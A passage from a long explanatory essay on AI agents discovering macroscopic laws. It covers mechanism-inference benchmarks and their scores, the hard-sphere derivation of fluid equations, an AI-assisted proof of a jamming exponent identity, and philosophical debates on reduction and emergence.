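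Other details make the agents' scores look generous. The judges could run further experiments on a submitted mechanism to see what followed from it. When they had only the agent's own work and no simulator, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. The experts who read some of the submissions found several of the automatic judgements too lenient. A fusion scientist compared one of the best submissions to the work of a master's student.

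Their reading of the experiment logs is more useful than the scores for judging whether agents could find macroscopic laws. In one task about a worm's navigation, the agent chose which neurons to follow without establishing that they captured the relevant circuit and behaviour. Choosing macroscopic variables requires the same check. In another task, the agent adjusted the connection strengths until the model gave the desired response, then presented the fit as an explanation. Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that one of its results for a fusion reactor might be a numerical artefact, but didn't run the simple test that would have shown whether it was.

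Some of this reflects what the agents were trying to do. When Geng and colleagues told Claude Fable 5.1 that a good mechanism should also help future exploration, the insight part of its overall score rose by 10.0 percentage points on one task and 7.9 on another. Giving it the experts' questions raised the insight part by 32.5 and 15.8 points. The agent could evidently do more than it did unprompted, but a scientist studying a new phenomenon doesn't have a list of the questions its explanation will answer.

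### Hypotheses in words

Scientists first describe many mechanisms in words rather than formulas. For example, a catalyst may slow down because molecules gradually block the places where the reaction happens. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) introduced MechHypoBench in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* to test whether agents can infer such descriptions from data. They turned mechanisms from 244 papers into numerical models and used them to generate responses under conditions taken from 150 unrelated real datasets. They also replaced terms that might give away the source.

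The agent analyses part of the data and writes a hypothesis. A separate language model then reads only the hypothesis and estimates how likely a response is to rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes. The main score is the percentage of cases in which the outcome it rated most likely is correct.

| Hypothesis | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
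| True mechanism in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Mechanism from a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

Words alone lose some information, so the highest realistic score is about 85%. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored well below that but clearly above an irrelevant mechanism. The other language models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 28–34% on the hard tasks, below the irrelevant mechanism.

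Missing or invalid answers, which Xie and colleagues scored as no hypothesis, explain part of the low scores. In the worst case, they made up 86 of 300 answers. An average of 30% would then correspond to about 35% on the valid answers, which is still low.

A second score takes confidence into account. It averages −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct direction, so lower is better. Assigning one-third to each direction would give ln 3, or 1.10. On the hard tasks, the irrelevant mechanism scored 3.15 because it led to confident mistakes. Even the hypotheses from the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 1.32 on these tasks, which is worse than an even guess. On the easy tasks they scored 0.93.

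The agents had also overlooked evidence in the data they already had. On a subset of 40 tasks, Xie and colleagues gave them summaries of how the response varied in that data, which raised the main score by 10 percentage points for both agents tested. Asking the agents to keep careful records of their own findings added only about 2 points, since an agent can't record a pattern it hasn't noticed.

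### What a low score can mean

Benchmark scores can understate what a model can do because some correct answers are marked wrong. In 2026 researchers at Yale re-examined 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found few true physics errors among them. A benchmark can reject a correct answer because the question was ambiguous, the reference answer was mistaken or the grader failed to recognise an equivalent form.

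This objection applies to some tests of discovery more than others. Formula recovery depends on recognising equivalent expressions, and MechHypoBench depends on how another model interprets the hypothesis, so both could mark good work as wrong. MechBench reduces this risk by comparing predicted quantities instead of wording. In EurekaBench, the experts' reviews suggest that some weak work was marked as good, and stricter regrading might lower the agents' insight scores.

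The choice of model matters at least as much. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model in the MechHypoBench study, which did not include GPT-6 Astra. On MechBench, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra more than tripled the number of mechanisms recovered. Nobody seems to have published results on these three benchmarks for models newer than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The MechBench problems to watch are those with five alterations to the familiar mechanism, where GPT-6 Astra recovered half of the laws but only 12.5% of the mechanisms.

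## Deriving macroscopic laws by proof

An agent that fits D = a²/2τ to simulated walkers has evidence only for step lengths and times like those it tried, whereas the derivation covers every case that meets its conditions. Walkers that tend to keep their direction violate those conditions, so the derivation, unlike the fit, lets us predict that the formula will fail for them at short times.

A proof also bounds the size of the terms that physicists drop in a less formal derivation. This makes a proof much harder, and mathematicians completed one for a fluid made of particles that obey Newton's laws only in 2025. Some macroscopic questions are undecidable, so no general method can answer them all.

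### From colliding spheres to a flowing gas

The sixth of the 23 problems David Hilbert posed in 1900 asked for an axiomatic treatment of physics. He later singled out a more concrete task within it, which was to make rigorous the limits in Boltzmann's sketch of how the motion of atoms leads to the motion of a gas. Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, did so for a gas of hard spheres. People did this work, and Quanta Magazine's *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math* (2025) describes months of almost daily video calls in which the three were constantly stuck.

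The proof concerns N spheres of diameter ε in a box of side 1. A sphere that leaves through one wall re-enters through the opposite one. The spheres move in straight lines between collisions, and when two of them touch, they exchange the parts of their velocities that point along the line between their centres. The starting positions and velocities are random and almost independent, but the motion after that is deterministic. This is an advance on 2014, when Lebowitz wrote that most rigorous derivations needed randomness in the rules of motion themselves.

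The proof takes two limits. In the first, N grows and ε shrinks while Γ = Nε² stays fixed. A sphere moving at speed 1 sweeps out a tube of radius ε and hits roughly πNε² others per unit of time, so Γ measures the collision rate. Halving the diameter means using four times as many spheres. In this limit, the density n(x,v,t) of spheres at position x with velocity v obeys Boltzmann's equation,

∂n/∂t + v·∇n = ΓQ(n,n).

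The left side describes free flight. Q is the rate at which collisions knock spheres into velocity v, minus the rate at which they knock spheres out of it.

The exact equation contains the probability of finding two spheres about to collide, which n does not determine. Boltzmann replaced this probability with the product of two values of n, much like the mean-field closure for crowded walkers. The replacement is justified if spheres that meet have almost never influenced each other before. Deng and colleagues proved that the closure becomes exact in the limit. For any group of up to |log ε| spheres, the total difference between the joint density and the product is at most a fixed positive power of ε.

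In the second limit the collision rate Γ also grows, so the velocities near each point settle into a bell curve. The local density, mean velocity and temperature describe this curve completely. Conservation of mass, momentum and energy then gives Euler's equations for a fluid without viscosity.

To get viscosity, Deng and colleagues start with a gas close to equilibrium, in which the flow is slower than the molecules by a factor of about Γ, and follow it for a time proportional to Γ. The result is the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations,

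∂u/∂t + u·∇u = −∇p + μ₁∇²u, ∇·u = 0,

∂ρ/∂t + u·∇ρ = μ₂∇²ρ,

where u is the rescaled flow velocity, p the pressure and ρ the small deviation of the density from its average. Where the gas is warmer it is also thinner, so the last equation describes heat as well, and in a gas at rest it is the diffusion equation again. The collision rule determines μ₁ and μ₂, which leaves nothing to fit. And just as the walkers gave different laws depending on whether a²/τ or a/τ stayed fixed, the same spheres give Euler's equations or Navier–Stokes depending on the scaling.

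Other mathematicians had already proved versions of this second step. The first step was the obstacle, because its result had to hold for long enough to be used in the second.

### Past the first collision

In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that hard spheres obey Boltzmann's equation, but only for a time so short that most of them have not yet collided once. A derivation of viscous flow has to cover far more collisions. The collision rate is about Γ and the time is proportional to Γ, so each sphere collides about Γ² times, and the derivation takes the limit as Γ goes to infinity.

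Lanford writes the density as a sum over the number of past collisions. He bounds the term with k collisions by an estimate of the form (Ct)ᵏ, where C depends on the gas, which guarantees convergence only for times below 1/C. The gas need not do anything unusual at that time. The series 1 − t + t² − t³ + … also fails at t = 1, although the function it represents, 1/(1+t), is well behaved there. A new series started at t = ½ works up to t = 2, and another can go further.

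Deng, Hani and Ma did something similar in 2024 for spheres in infinite space. They cut the time interval into short layers, within which an estimate like Lanford's works. Getting from one layer to the next is difficult because Lanford's argument starts from almost independent spheres, and after one layer some of them have collided and are no longer quite independent. Restarting the argument as if they were would assume what has to be proved. Deng, Hani and Ma therefore carry the correlations forward, as a sum over collision histories that can reach back through all the earlier layers, and show that the total effect of the correlations stays small.

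The dangerous histories are those in which spheres that have already influenced each other meet again. Each such meeting is unlikely because the spheres must be moving in almost exactly the right directions. In the box, for instance, two spheres can collide, travel around in opposite directions and collide again, but only if their relative velocity points almost exactly along one of a limited number of directions. The fraction of velocities that do is about ε², or one in a hundred million for spheres a ten-thousandth as wide as the box.

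But there are also enormously many possible histories, some with long chains of collisions among many spheres. Deng and colleagues use an algorithm that cuts each history into small pieces, whose probabilities they can estimate separately and then multiply. They have to choose the cuts so that enough factors of ε remain to outweigh the number of histories. Deng and Hani had developed the idea for interacting waves and had to rework it for particles, which, unlike waves, bounce off each other. The box made the proof harder still, because a given number of spheres can collide any number of times in it, whereas in infinite space they can collide only so many times before they fly apart.

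The proof also addresses an old puzzle about time. Newton's laws work equally well backwards, but Boltzmann's equation does not, because it makes entropy rise. If someone reversed every velocity in a gas that had spread out, the gas would contract again. The theorem is compatible with this because it concerns random starting arrangements, and the reversed gas is one of the rare arrangements in which the spheres' positions and velocities are exactly those needed to undo their collisions.

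How far does all this reach in numbers? The theorem requires the number of collisions per sphere, Γ² in a flow followed for one unit of rescaled time, to be much smaller than

√(log|log ε|),

which grows absurdly slowly. Suppose "much smaller" meant only "no larger". For ten collisions per sphere, log|log ε| would have to reach 100, so ε would be 1 divided by a number with more than 10⁴³ digits. A molecule in ordinary air collides billions of times a second. The theorem therefore establishes that the fluid equations are the correct limit, but it gives no usable estimate of their error in a real gas. Deng and colleagues write that a better bound seems hard to get with their methods. Physicists' confidence in the equations for air still rests on measurements and on less formal derivations.

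### A gas, but not a liquid

The spheres fill a fraction πNε³/6 of the box, or πΓε/6, which goes to zero with ε when Γ is fixed. Within weeks of the paper's appearance, the philosopher of physics Shan Gao objected on this basis that the derivation covers only a dilute gas (*Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, 2025). Gao argues that a true fluid is dense and that its behaviour depends on forces among many molecules at once. Gao adds that raising the collision rate would eventually make the gas dense, and that repeated collisions would then destroy the independence that Boltzmann's equation requires.

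This second argument does not work against the theorem as stated. Gao considers Γ growing as fast as 1/ε or faster, but the theorem excludes both cases because it requires Γ to grow more slowly than the fourth root of log|log ε|. Γε therefore still goes to zero, and the gas has more collisions while remaining as dilute as the first step requires.

The first argument is right about the proof's scope but misuses the word "fluid", which also covers gases such as air. Air molecules fill less than a thousandth of the space around them at sea level, and engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft. In a simple liquid such as argon, the molecules fill more than 40% of the space, and the proof doesn't apply. The derived equations show this limitation. In the Euler case, the pressure is p = ρT in suitable units, which is the ideal gas law and doesn't account for the size of the molecules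 or the attraction that holds a liquid together. The proof therefore doesn't supply, for example, the Navier–Stokes part of the learned equations for polymer solutions, because the solvent is a liquid.

Whether Hilbert's problem is solved therefore depends partly on what Hilbert asked. The passage that Deng and colleagues quote refers to Boltzmann's work and to the limits "there merely indicated", which favours their reading, and in their abstract they claim only the route through Boltzmann's theory. When Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026, the citation in the International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) specified "rarefied gases". For liquids, Gao suggests starting from the Enskog equation, which modifies Boltzmann's equation for finite density.

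### What happens when the fluid equations fail

The theorem also holds only for as long as the fluid equations have a smooth solution, a condition that looked like a technicality in 2025. Mathematicians have long known that the Navier–Stokes equations always have one in two dimensions. Nobody knew then whether the same was true in three dimensions, and the question was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

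AI has since settled the Navier–Stokes problem. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity, at which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running on an internal model found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains, the strategy came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out how to build a singularity from an infinite cascade of well-behaved flows, but needed a force that was not smooth.

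No outside force acts on the spheres in the derivation, so a later result is more directly relevant to it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof, made with heavy use of AI and formalized in Lean, that a singularity can form without an outside force. Tao (2026) outlines the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The first step is to compute an approximate solution that repeats itself on ever smaller scales, and the second is to prove that an exact solution lies close to it.

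The assumption of smoothness is therefore a real restriction in three dimensions, but the derivation still applies to any smooth flow up to the moment before a singularity. The two results are consistent, because the derivation assumes that the flow is much slower than the molecules and varies little over the distance between collisions, and neither can remain true near a singularity. The effective theory breaks down there, while the spheres keep moving at finite speeds because their total energy is fixed. One would have to go back to the particles to find out what the gas does next.

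Unlike the derivation, these proofs start from the macroscopic equations and establish a consequence of them without using the microscopic theory.

### The missing identity in jamming

AI has also contributed to a derivation that does begin with particles. If you pour sand into a jar and press it down, at some density the grains lock together and the pile becomes rigid, though the grains are as disordered as before. Physicists call this jamming. Close to the transition, several quantities follow power laws whose exponents are very similar in different numbers of dimensions. The number of pairs of grains separated by a small gap h is proportional to h^(−α), so near-contacts are very common. The number of contacts that carry a small force F is proportional to F^θ, so very weak contacts are rare.

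In 2012 Matthieu Wyart argued that the two exponents are linked because a jammed packing is only just stable. In outline, forcing open the weakest of N contacts, which carries a force F, by a distance s costs energy proportional to Fs. It also shifts the other grains, which releases energy proportional to Ns². Beyond s ≈ F/N the packing would collapse into a denser one unless another gap closes first and stops it. The smallest gap must therefore be no larger than about F/N.

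The power laws say how small these extremes are. Among N contacts the weakest force is about N^(−1/(1+θ)), and the smallest gap is about N^(−1/(1−α)). A packing at the very edge of stability has a smallest gap of about F/N, so

1/(1−α) = 1 + 1/(1+θ), which rearranges to α = 1/(2+θ).

This is a macroscopic law in a modest sense, a relation between two measurable exponents that does not mention any particular grain.

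A second theory arrives at the same exponents from an entirely different direction. In 2014 Patrick Charbonneau, Jorge Kurchan, Giorgio Parisi, Pierfrancesco Urbani and Francesco Zamponi solved the statistical mechanics of dense hard spheres in the limit of infinitely many dimensions, where the problem becomes simpler. Near jamming, their solution depends on three numbers, a, b and c, with α = a/b and θ = (c−a)/(b−c). They derived b = (1+c)/2. Their computer calculations gave

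a = 0.29213, b = 0.70787, c = 0.41574,

and a + b came out as 1 to every digit they computed, but they couldn't prove that it was exactly 1.

The missing relation is just what Wyart's law requires. If b = (1+c)/2 then c = 2b − 1, and if a + b = 1 then a = 1 − b. Substituting both into θ gives

θ = (2b − 1 − 1 + b)/(b − 2b + 1) = (3b − 2)/(1 − b),

and adding 2 gives

2 + θ = (2 − 2b + 3b − 2)/(1 − b) = b/(1 − b) = b/a = 1/α.

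So α = 1/(2+θ). With the numbers above, θ is 0.42311 and α is 0.41269, which is 1/2.42311. Without a proof, though, the agreement between the two theories could have been a very close coincidence.

Parisi and Zamponi (2026), in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming*, supply the proof, which they obtained in conversation with Anthropic's Claude. The theory contains two functions of a variable t. One of them, J(t), solves a nonlinear equation. The other, p₁(t), comes from a probability and solves a linear equation whose coefficients involve J, a, b and c. The proof combines J″ with a step function to get a function f(t), which falls from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right. It then multiplies the equation for p₁ by f(1−f) and integrates by parts, as in the weak form of equation discovery. Nearly everything cancels, leaving

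c(A − 2B) = (1 − a − b)K,

where A is the integral of p₁(f′)², B that of p₁f²(1−f) and K that of p₁f(1−f).

The 2014 paper had already shown that A = 2B, which means the glassy state is only marginally stable. The left side is therefore zero, so a + b must equal 1 unless K is zero. Since p₁ is positive, K is positive as long as f stays between 0 and 1.

That last condition was harder to prove, because the equation for J also has unphysical solutions in which f becomes negative. The proof uses the fuller equations from which f comes and shows that they have the form of a Fisher–KPP equation, which models growth and spread in population biology. In this model, a population that starts between zero and the largest size its surroundings can support stays in that range. The same argument shows that f stays between 0 and 1.

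Parisi and Zamponi supplied the problem, the conjectured answer and all the starting equations, including A = 2B. They first had Claude solve the equations numerically to check the conjecture to high precision, and asked for a proof only at the end. The whole conversation took 40 prompts. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 "essentially derived the proof by itself, with minimal supervision from us", while an older model, Sonnet 4.6, helped refine minor steps. Parisi and Zamponi found inconsistencies in an early version, which the model corrected, and they checked and edited the final text.

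This is an example of the fourth of the five achievements, deriving a law from the microscopic theory. It is a case of recovery, because Wyart had predicted the relation 14 years earlier and the variables had already been identified. Claude supplied only the last step of the derivation. The 2014 paper did the long derivation from spheres to the equations for J and p₁, and Parisi and Zamponi assume parts of it, including that the solution exists and that the scaling near jamming is valid. The result holds in infinitely many dimensions, so it does not explain why packings in two or three dimensions have such similar exponents. It also does not give the exponents' values, which still have to be found by solving the equations numerically.

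Within those limits it's a substantial contribution. It shows that two senses in which a packing can be "only just stable", one about its forces and the other about the set of all its possible states, lead to the same relation between exponents. Experts had wanted this for 12 years. Parisi and Zamponi are also frank about why they missed it. They expected a deep, hidden relationship between p₁ and J, and looked for that instead of trying the simple approach. It's hard to see that the simple approach will work until the many terms cancel.

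## Philosophical views on reduction and emergence

The proofs for dilute gases and jammed spheres show that some macroscopic laws follow from a microscopic theory. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether all macroscopic laws do, and part of the disagreement is about what it means for a law to "follow". Researchers could use learning systems to test some of their claims.

### Reduction as deduction

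In 1961 the philosopher Ernest Nagel described reduction as the deduction of one theory from another. Butterfield (2011) restates this idea in *Less is Different*, saying that the claims of a less detailed theory follow from a more detailed one once we add definitions of the terms that only the less detailed theory uses. Philosophers call these definitions bridge principles.

The ideal gas law shows why deductions need them. Take N molecules of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L and volume V. A molecule that moves towards one wall at speed vₓ hits it once every 2L/vₓ and delivers a momentum of 2mvₓ each time, so it exerts an average force of mvₓ²/L. Adding up the molecules, dividing by the area L² and treating all three directions alike gives the pressure p:

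pV = ⅔N⟨½mv²⟩.

So far, the derivation from Newton's laws has not used temperature. The bridge principle ⟨½mv²⟩ = (3/2)kT introduces it, giving pV = NkT.

In these terms, much of the search for macroscopic variables is a search for bridge principles. For example, Kuroyanagi and Yuge's network turned snapshots of a gas into a number that behaved like entropy.

Some philosophers accept a weaker relation called supervenience, in which the microscopic state fixes every macroscopic property. The list of microscopic states that share a property may still be infinite and have no pattern. Butterfield considers this relation too weak to give much insight. A trained network provides more than supervenience because it is a finite definition that anyone can apply to a new snapshot, even if nobody can interpret it.

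### Anderson's objection

Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepts that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, but he rejects the inference that someone who knew them could "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe". His main example is broken symmetry, which he introduces with the ammonia molecule.

Chemists describe ammonia as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens are positively charged, so the pyramid has an electric dipole moment. But in quantum mechanics, a state that doesn't change with time can't have a dipole moment, because it must be as symmetric as the laws. The nitrogen tunnels back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens about 3×10¹⁰ times a second, so the unchanging state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverted form, and has no dipole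 moment.

Heavier molecules turn inside out more slowly. Hydrogen phosphide does so at a tenth of the rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never does. Some crystals have a dipole moment that would not reverse by itself within the age of the universe. The laws are the same for both directions, but the crystal's dipole moment points in only one, so physicists say the symmetry is broken.

The exact unchanging state of such a crystal would be the symmetric mixture, which does not look like any crystal in a laboratory. Anderson challenges readers to predict the behaviour of ammonia from quantum mechanics without first imagining the lopsided pyramid. Superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals, was even harder to explain. Physicists had all the necessary laws for 30 years before anyone explained it.

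This history is good evidence that the step is hard for people. Anderson's remarks about computers have held up less well. He wrote that to derive the shape of an atomic nucleus from the fundamental laws, a computer would have to solve a problem with infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite system, and he called both impossible. The hydrogen simulations avoided the infinite problem by comparing boxes of different sizes, but the researchers already knew they were looking for a phase transition.

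### Behaviour that hardly depends on the atoms

Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, go further than Anderson. Physicists know the equation for the electrons and nuclei of everyday matter, but Laughlin and Pines wrote that no computer would ever solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. The memory required grows exponentially with the number of particles, so if one particle takes 1,000 numbers to describe, ten take 10³⁰.

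They also describe "quantum protectorates", stable states of matter whose low-energy behaviour depends on a general organizing principle rather than on microscopic details. A crystal is the simplest example. Every crystal carries sound because its atoms form a lattice, which breaks the symmetry of empty space, so measuring the sound reveals little about the atoms. Some effects of this kind are exact. For example, simple electrical measurements on superconducting rings give a combination of fundamental constants to high accuracy.

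Laughlin and Pines conclude that nobody can deduce such effects from the microscopic equation, because approximate calculations cannot predict exact results and because the effects would persist even if the equation were different. Neither reason is sufficient. One can prove an exact result without solving the equations, such as that the total momentum of colliding spheres stays constant whatever paths they take. And a law that follows from many microscopic theories still follows from each of them. For example, the diffusion equation can be derived for random walkers with very different step rules.

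It is harder to dismiss their more practical claim that a person locked in a room with the microscopic equation could not work out the emergent rules without experiments.

### Three claims about emergence

People use the word "emergence" for at least three claims, and evidence against one may not affect the others.

The most radical view is that some macroscopic laws do not follow from the parts, which philosophers now call strong emergence. Broad (1925), in *The Mind and its Place in Nature*, warned that if new types of law exist at certain levels, scientists who insist on mechanistic explanations may ignore or distort the facts. He still thought such explanations worth attempting, because even a failed one teaches researchers a lot about the details. According to Closer to Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors*, Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers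 who could see atoms and deduce the structure of ammonia, but could not deduce its smell.

Chemical bonds once looked like another good example. Nobody could explain by calculation why hydrogen atoms form molecules until 1927, when Walter Heitler and Fritz London did it with quantum mechanics. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, calls a modern version of strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic", because the whole would have causal powers that do not come from its parts. He adds that its defenders kept citing the same papers on embryonic cells and consciousness, most of them then about 25 years old.

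Bedau defends a weaker claim. A macroscopic state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and outside conditions, such as the starting arrangement, but only by simulation. His main example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are.

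Some patterns in the Game of Life can be predicted with very little simulation. A glider, made of five live cells, regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Simulating four steps is therefore enough to predict that it will have moved 250,000 cells diagonally after a million steps, if nothing gets in its way. The R pentomino also starts with five live cells, but it grows irregularly and throws out debris and gliders. The only known way to learn whether it grows forever is to simulate it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

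Laws can be weakly emergent too. One can run the Game of Life from many random starting patterns and measure how often a glider soon appears. That frequency is a small statistical law, and Bedau thinks observation is generally the only way to find such laws.

Bedau intends weak emergence to be a fact about which derivations exist, so even a being with unlimited computing speed would have to simulate the system. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that the definition really describes the limits of our knowledge. Bedau admits that there is usually no proof that a shortcut around the simulation doesn't exist, so finding a shortcut can overturn a particular claim of weak emergence.

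The third claim is that a law may follow by an ordinary derivation, but one that nobody would find without already having the macroscopic concept. Ammonia's pyramid and the shape of a nucleus are two such concepts. Anderson recalls that until about 1950 physicists thought of the nucleus as a featureless ball, although some nuclei behave as if shaped like a football or a plate. A few whirling particles don't strictly have such a shape, but imagining one made sense of the measurements. This claim matters most to anyone who hopes a machine will find new laws, because it is about discovery.

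### Sharp transitions in finite matter

Phase transitions are the usual test case for these ideas. Thermodynamics treats boiling as a sudden change, with a jump in density. Statistical mechanics derives such quantities from the partition function,

Z = Σ exp(−E/kT),

where the sum runs over all states of the system and E is the energy of each. For a finite number of spins, Z is a finite sum of smooth, positive terms. Its logarithm is therefore smooth, and so are the quantities that physicists calculate from it. Only an infinite system can have a true jump. Physicists took a long time to accept this, and at a meeting in 1937 Hendrik Kramers put the matter to a vote.

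But a kettle boils with a finite number of molecules. Some philosophers see this as evidence that molecular theory cannot account for boiling.

Butterfield disagrees. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with that of the parts or of smaller systems, and argues that one can deduce such behaviour by taking a limit. His example is a magnet in a magnetic field. Let h be the magnetic energy of one spin divided by kT. The average magnetization of a single spin is exactly tanh h, which rises gently with the field. Well below the critical temperature, N spins mostly point the same way and act almost like one large spin, so the magnetization per spin is roughly

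M = m tanh(Nmh),

where m is its value once the spins have settled on a direction. Suppose m is close to 1 and the field is weak, with h = 0.001. Then M is 0.001 for one spin, 0.76 for 1,000 spins and almost exactly 1 for 10,000. This is the same kind of curve that Istas and colleagues fitted to their hydrogen simulations. With 10²⁰ electron spins at room temperature, most of the change occurs within a field about ten trillion times weaker than the Earth's.

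As N goes to infinity, the curve becomes a step, but at exactly zero field M is zero for every finite N. The order of the limits therefore matters. M tends to m if N goes to infinity first and h then falls to zero, but it is zero if the limits are taken in the opposite order. Philosophers call such a limit singular. It seems much less mysterious to someone who watches the whole curve become steeper as N grows than to someone who looks only at zero field.

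Butterfield concludes that one can deduce the strict jump only in the limit, but that a weaker version, the only physically real one, already occurs in finite magnets. The limit can't describe a real magnet, because a magnet that kept growing would eventually be large enough for gravity, which the model ignores, to matter. Norton agrees in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* and explains why reduction and emergence seemed to conflict. Reduction relates a system's thermodynamic description to its statistical description, whereas emergence compares systems of few components with systems of many.

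In *Universality and RG Explanations*, Batterman (2017) gives the infinite limit a larger role because he wants to explain why different materials behave alike near their critical points. Just below the critical temperature T_c, the difference in density between a liquid and its vapour is proportional to (T_c − T)^β. He quotes older values of β: 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising model of a magnet. Later values for all three are near 0.33. The two-dimensional Ising model has a β of 1/8.

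Renormalization explains the agreement. Each step replaces blocks of spins with single spins. As the steps repeat, the rules for many materials at their critical points approach the same fixed point, a set of rules that a further step leaves unchanged. Most differences between the materials fade, but the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter still matter.

Only an infinite system can reach the fixed point. If each block is three spins wide, every step divides the correlation length, measured in the new spacing, by three. In a sample one centimetre wide, with atoms 0.3 nanometres apart, correlations can extend over at most 33 million spacings, and about 16 steps reduce that to a single spacing. Batterman therefore considers infinite systems necessary for the explanation, although he accepts that the explanation applies to real, finite systems because they start close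 to the infinite ones.

Wu (2021) replies in *Explaining Universality* that getting near the fixed point is enough. She defines a property that large finite systems can have and proves that, under certain conditions, it sorts systems into the same universality classes. This seems right, since the unimportant details shrink by a roughly constant factor at each step, so very little of them remains after 16 steps.

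Batterman also has an argument that does not depend on infinity. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who imagined a computer large enough to solve Schrödinger's equation for a material and give the right exponent. Fisher wrote that "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case". Similarly, the equations that Mengyi Chen and colleagues learned for the two-dimensional Ising model gave accurate critical exponents but did not explain why other two-dimensional magnets should share them.

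### What universality hides

Because of universality, a crude microscopic model may be enough to find a macroscopic law, but the law then reveals little about the parts. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured this with the Fisher information matrix,

g_μν = −Σ P(x) ∂² ln P(x)/∂θ_μ∂θ_ν,

where P(x) is the probability of observing x, the sum runs over all possible observations, and the θs are the microscopic parameters. Each eigenvalue shows how precisely the observations determine one combination of parameters. If one eigenvalue is 10¹⁰ times smaller than another, measuring its combination equally well takes 10¹⁰ times more data.

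They applied this to a random walker whose seven parameters are the probabilities of staying put or moving one, two or three sites in either direction. After one step, the walkers' positions reveal all seven equally well. After several steps, the easiest combination of parameters to measure is the one that changes the total number of walkers, followed by the drift and then the diffusion constant. Combinations that affect only the finer shape of the distribution become steadily harder to measure. If walkers never vanish and have no preferred direction, only the diffusion constant still matters at long times.

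The details disappear quickly. Suppose "even" walkers make each of the seven moves with probability 1/7. "Lazy" walkers stay put half the time, move two sites with probability 0.05 in each direction, and move three sites with probability 0.2 in each direction. Both have a mean square step of 4, and therefore the same diffusion constant. After one step, a few dozen walkers of each kind are enough to tell them apart, because about 14% of the even walkers and 50% of the lazy ones have not moved. After 1,000 steps, it takes about 170 million walkers for the difference in their distributions just to equal the sampling error.

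Machta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a two-dimensional Ising model with 13 parameters at its critical point. As they observed fewer of the spins, only two combinations of parameters remained easy to measure, the applied field and the distance from the critical temperature. In the same way, they write, a diffusion measurement cannot reveal the bond angle of a water molecule, and nobody needs that angle to understand the diffusion. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this reduction to a few parameter combinations "parameter-space compression" and distinguishes it from state-space compression, in which a few variables replace many.

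Universality makes some tasks easier for a learning system. For example, a learned force field with moderate errors may still give the right form of a law or the right critical exponents. But errors can change the other numbers in the law, which are not universal. Water and carbon dioxide have the same exponents, but their critical temperatures are 647 K and 304 K. In hydrogen, small errors in the energies moved or even removed the predicted transition.

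Inferring the parts from the law becomes harder. An agent that sees only the density of walkers after thousands of steps cannot realistically recover their seven step probabilities, however capable it is. MechBench is designed to exclude problems with this ambiguity, but someone studying a real material cannot exclude them.

### What a successful learning system would refute

If a program given only a microscopic theory produced a macroscopic law that experiments later confirmed, this would refute strong emergence for that law. The learned force fields for water come close to this, since one predicted roughly where an experiment later placed the second critical point. A failure would prove much less, because the program might have missed the derivation. Success with molecules would also not address Broad's example of smell, which concerns what an experience is like.

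Under Bedau's definition, a law that one can get only from simulations is weakly emergent. Researchers trained most of the learned closures on many simulations, so these closures do not refute the claim that the laws are weakly emergent, however fast they run afterwards. A derivation without simulation would refute it, and Deng, Hani and Ma's proof provides such a derivation for the equations of a dilute gas.

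Machine learning can most directly test the claim that nobody would find certain laws without first having the relevant concept. Gökmen and colleagues' program found a previously unknown variable for dimers on a quasicrystal, but people chose the blocks and worked out what the variable meant. Language models have a different problem, because their training text already covers most of the concepts physicists use.

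A fairer test would use a model trained only on physics texts from before 1956, with every mention of superconductivity removed. If the model worked out from quantum mechanics that electrons in a cold metal can form pairs and flow without resistance, that would refute Laughlin and Pines' claim about the locked room, at least for ordinary superconductors, and count against Anderson's expectation that building up from the parts is "all but impossible". It would not refute Anderson's main claim, which is only that knowing the laws does not guarantee the ability to reconstruct the world from them.

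Butterfield could count the result as another case in which emergence is compatible with deduction. Batterman would be satisfied only if the model also explained why so many different metals behave the same way.

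## Undecidability and computational irreducibility

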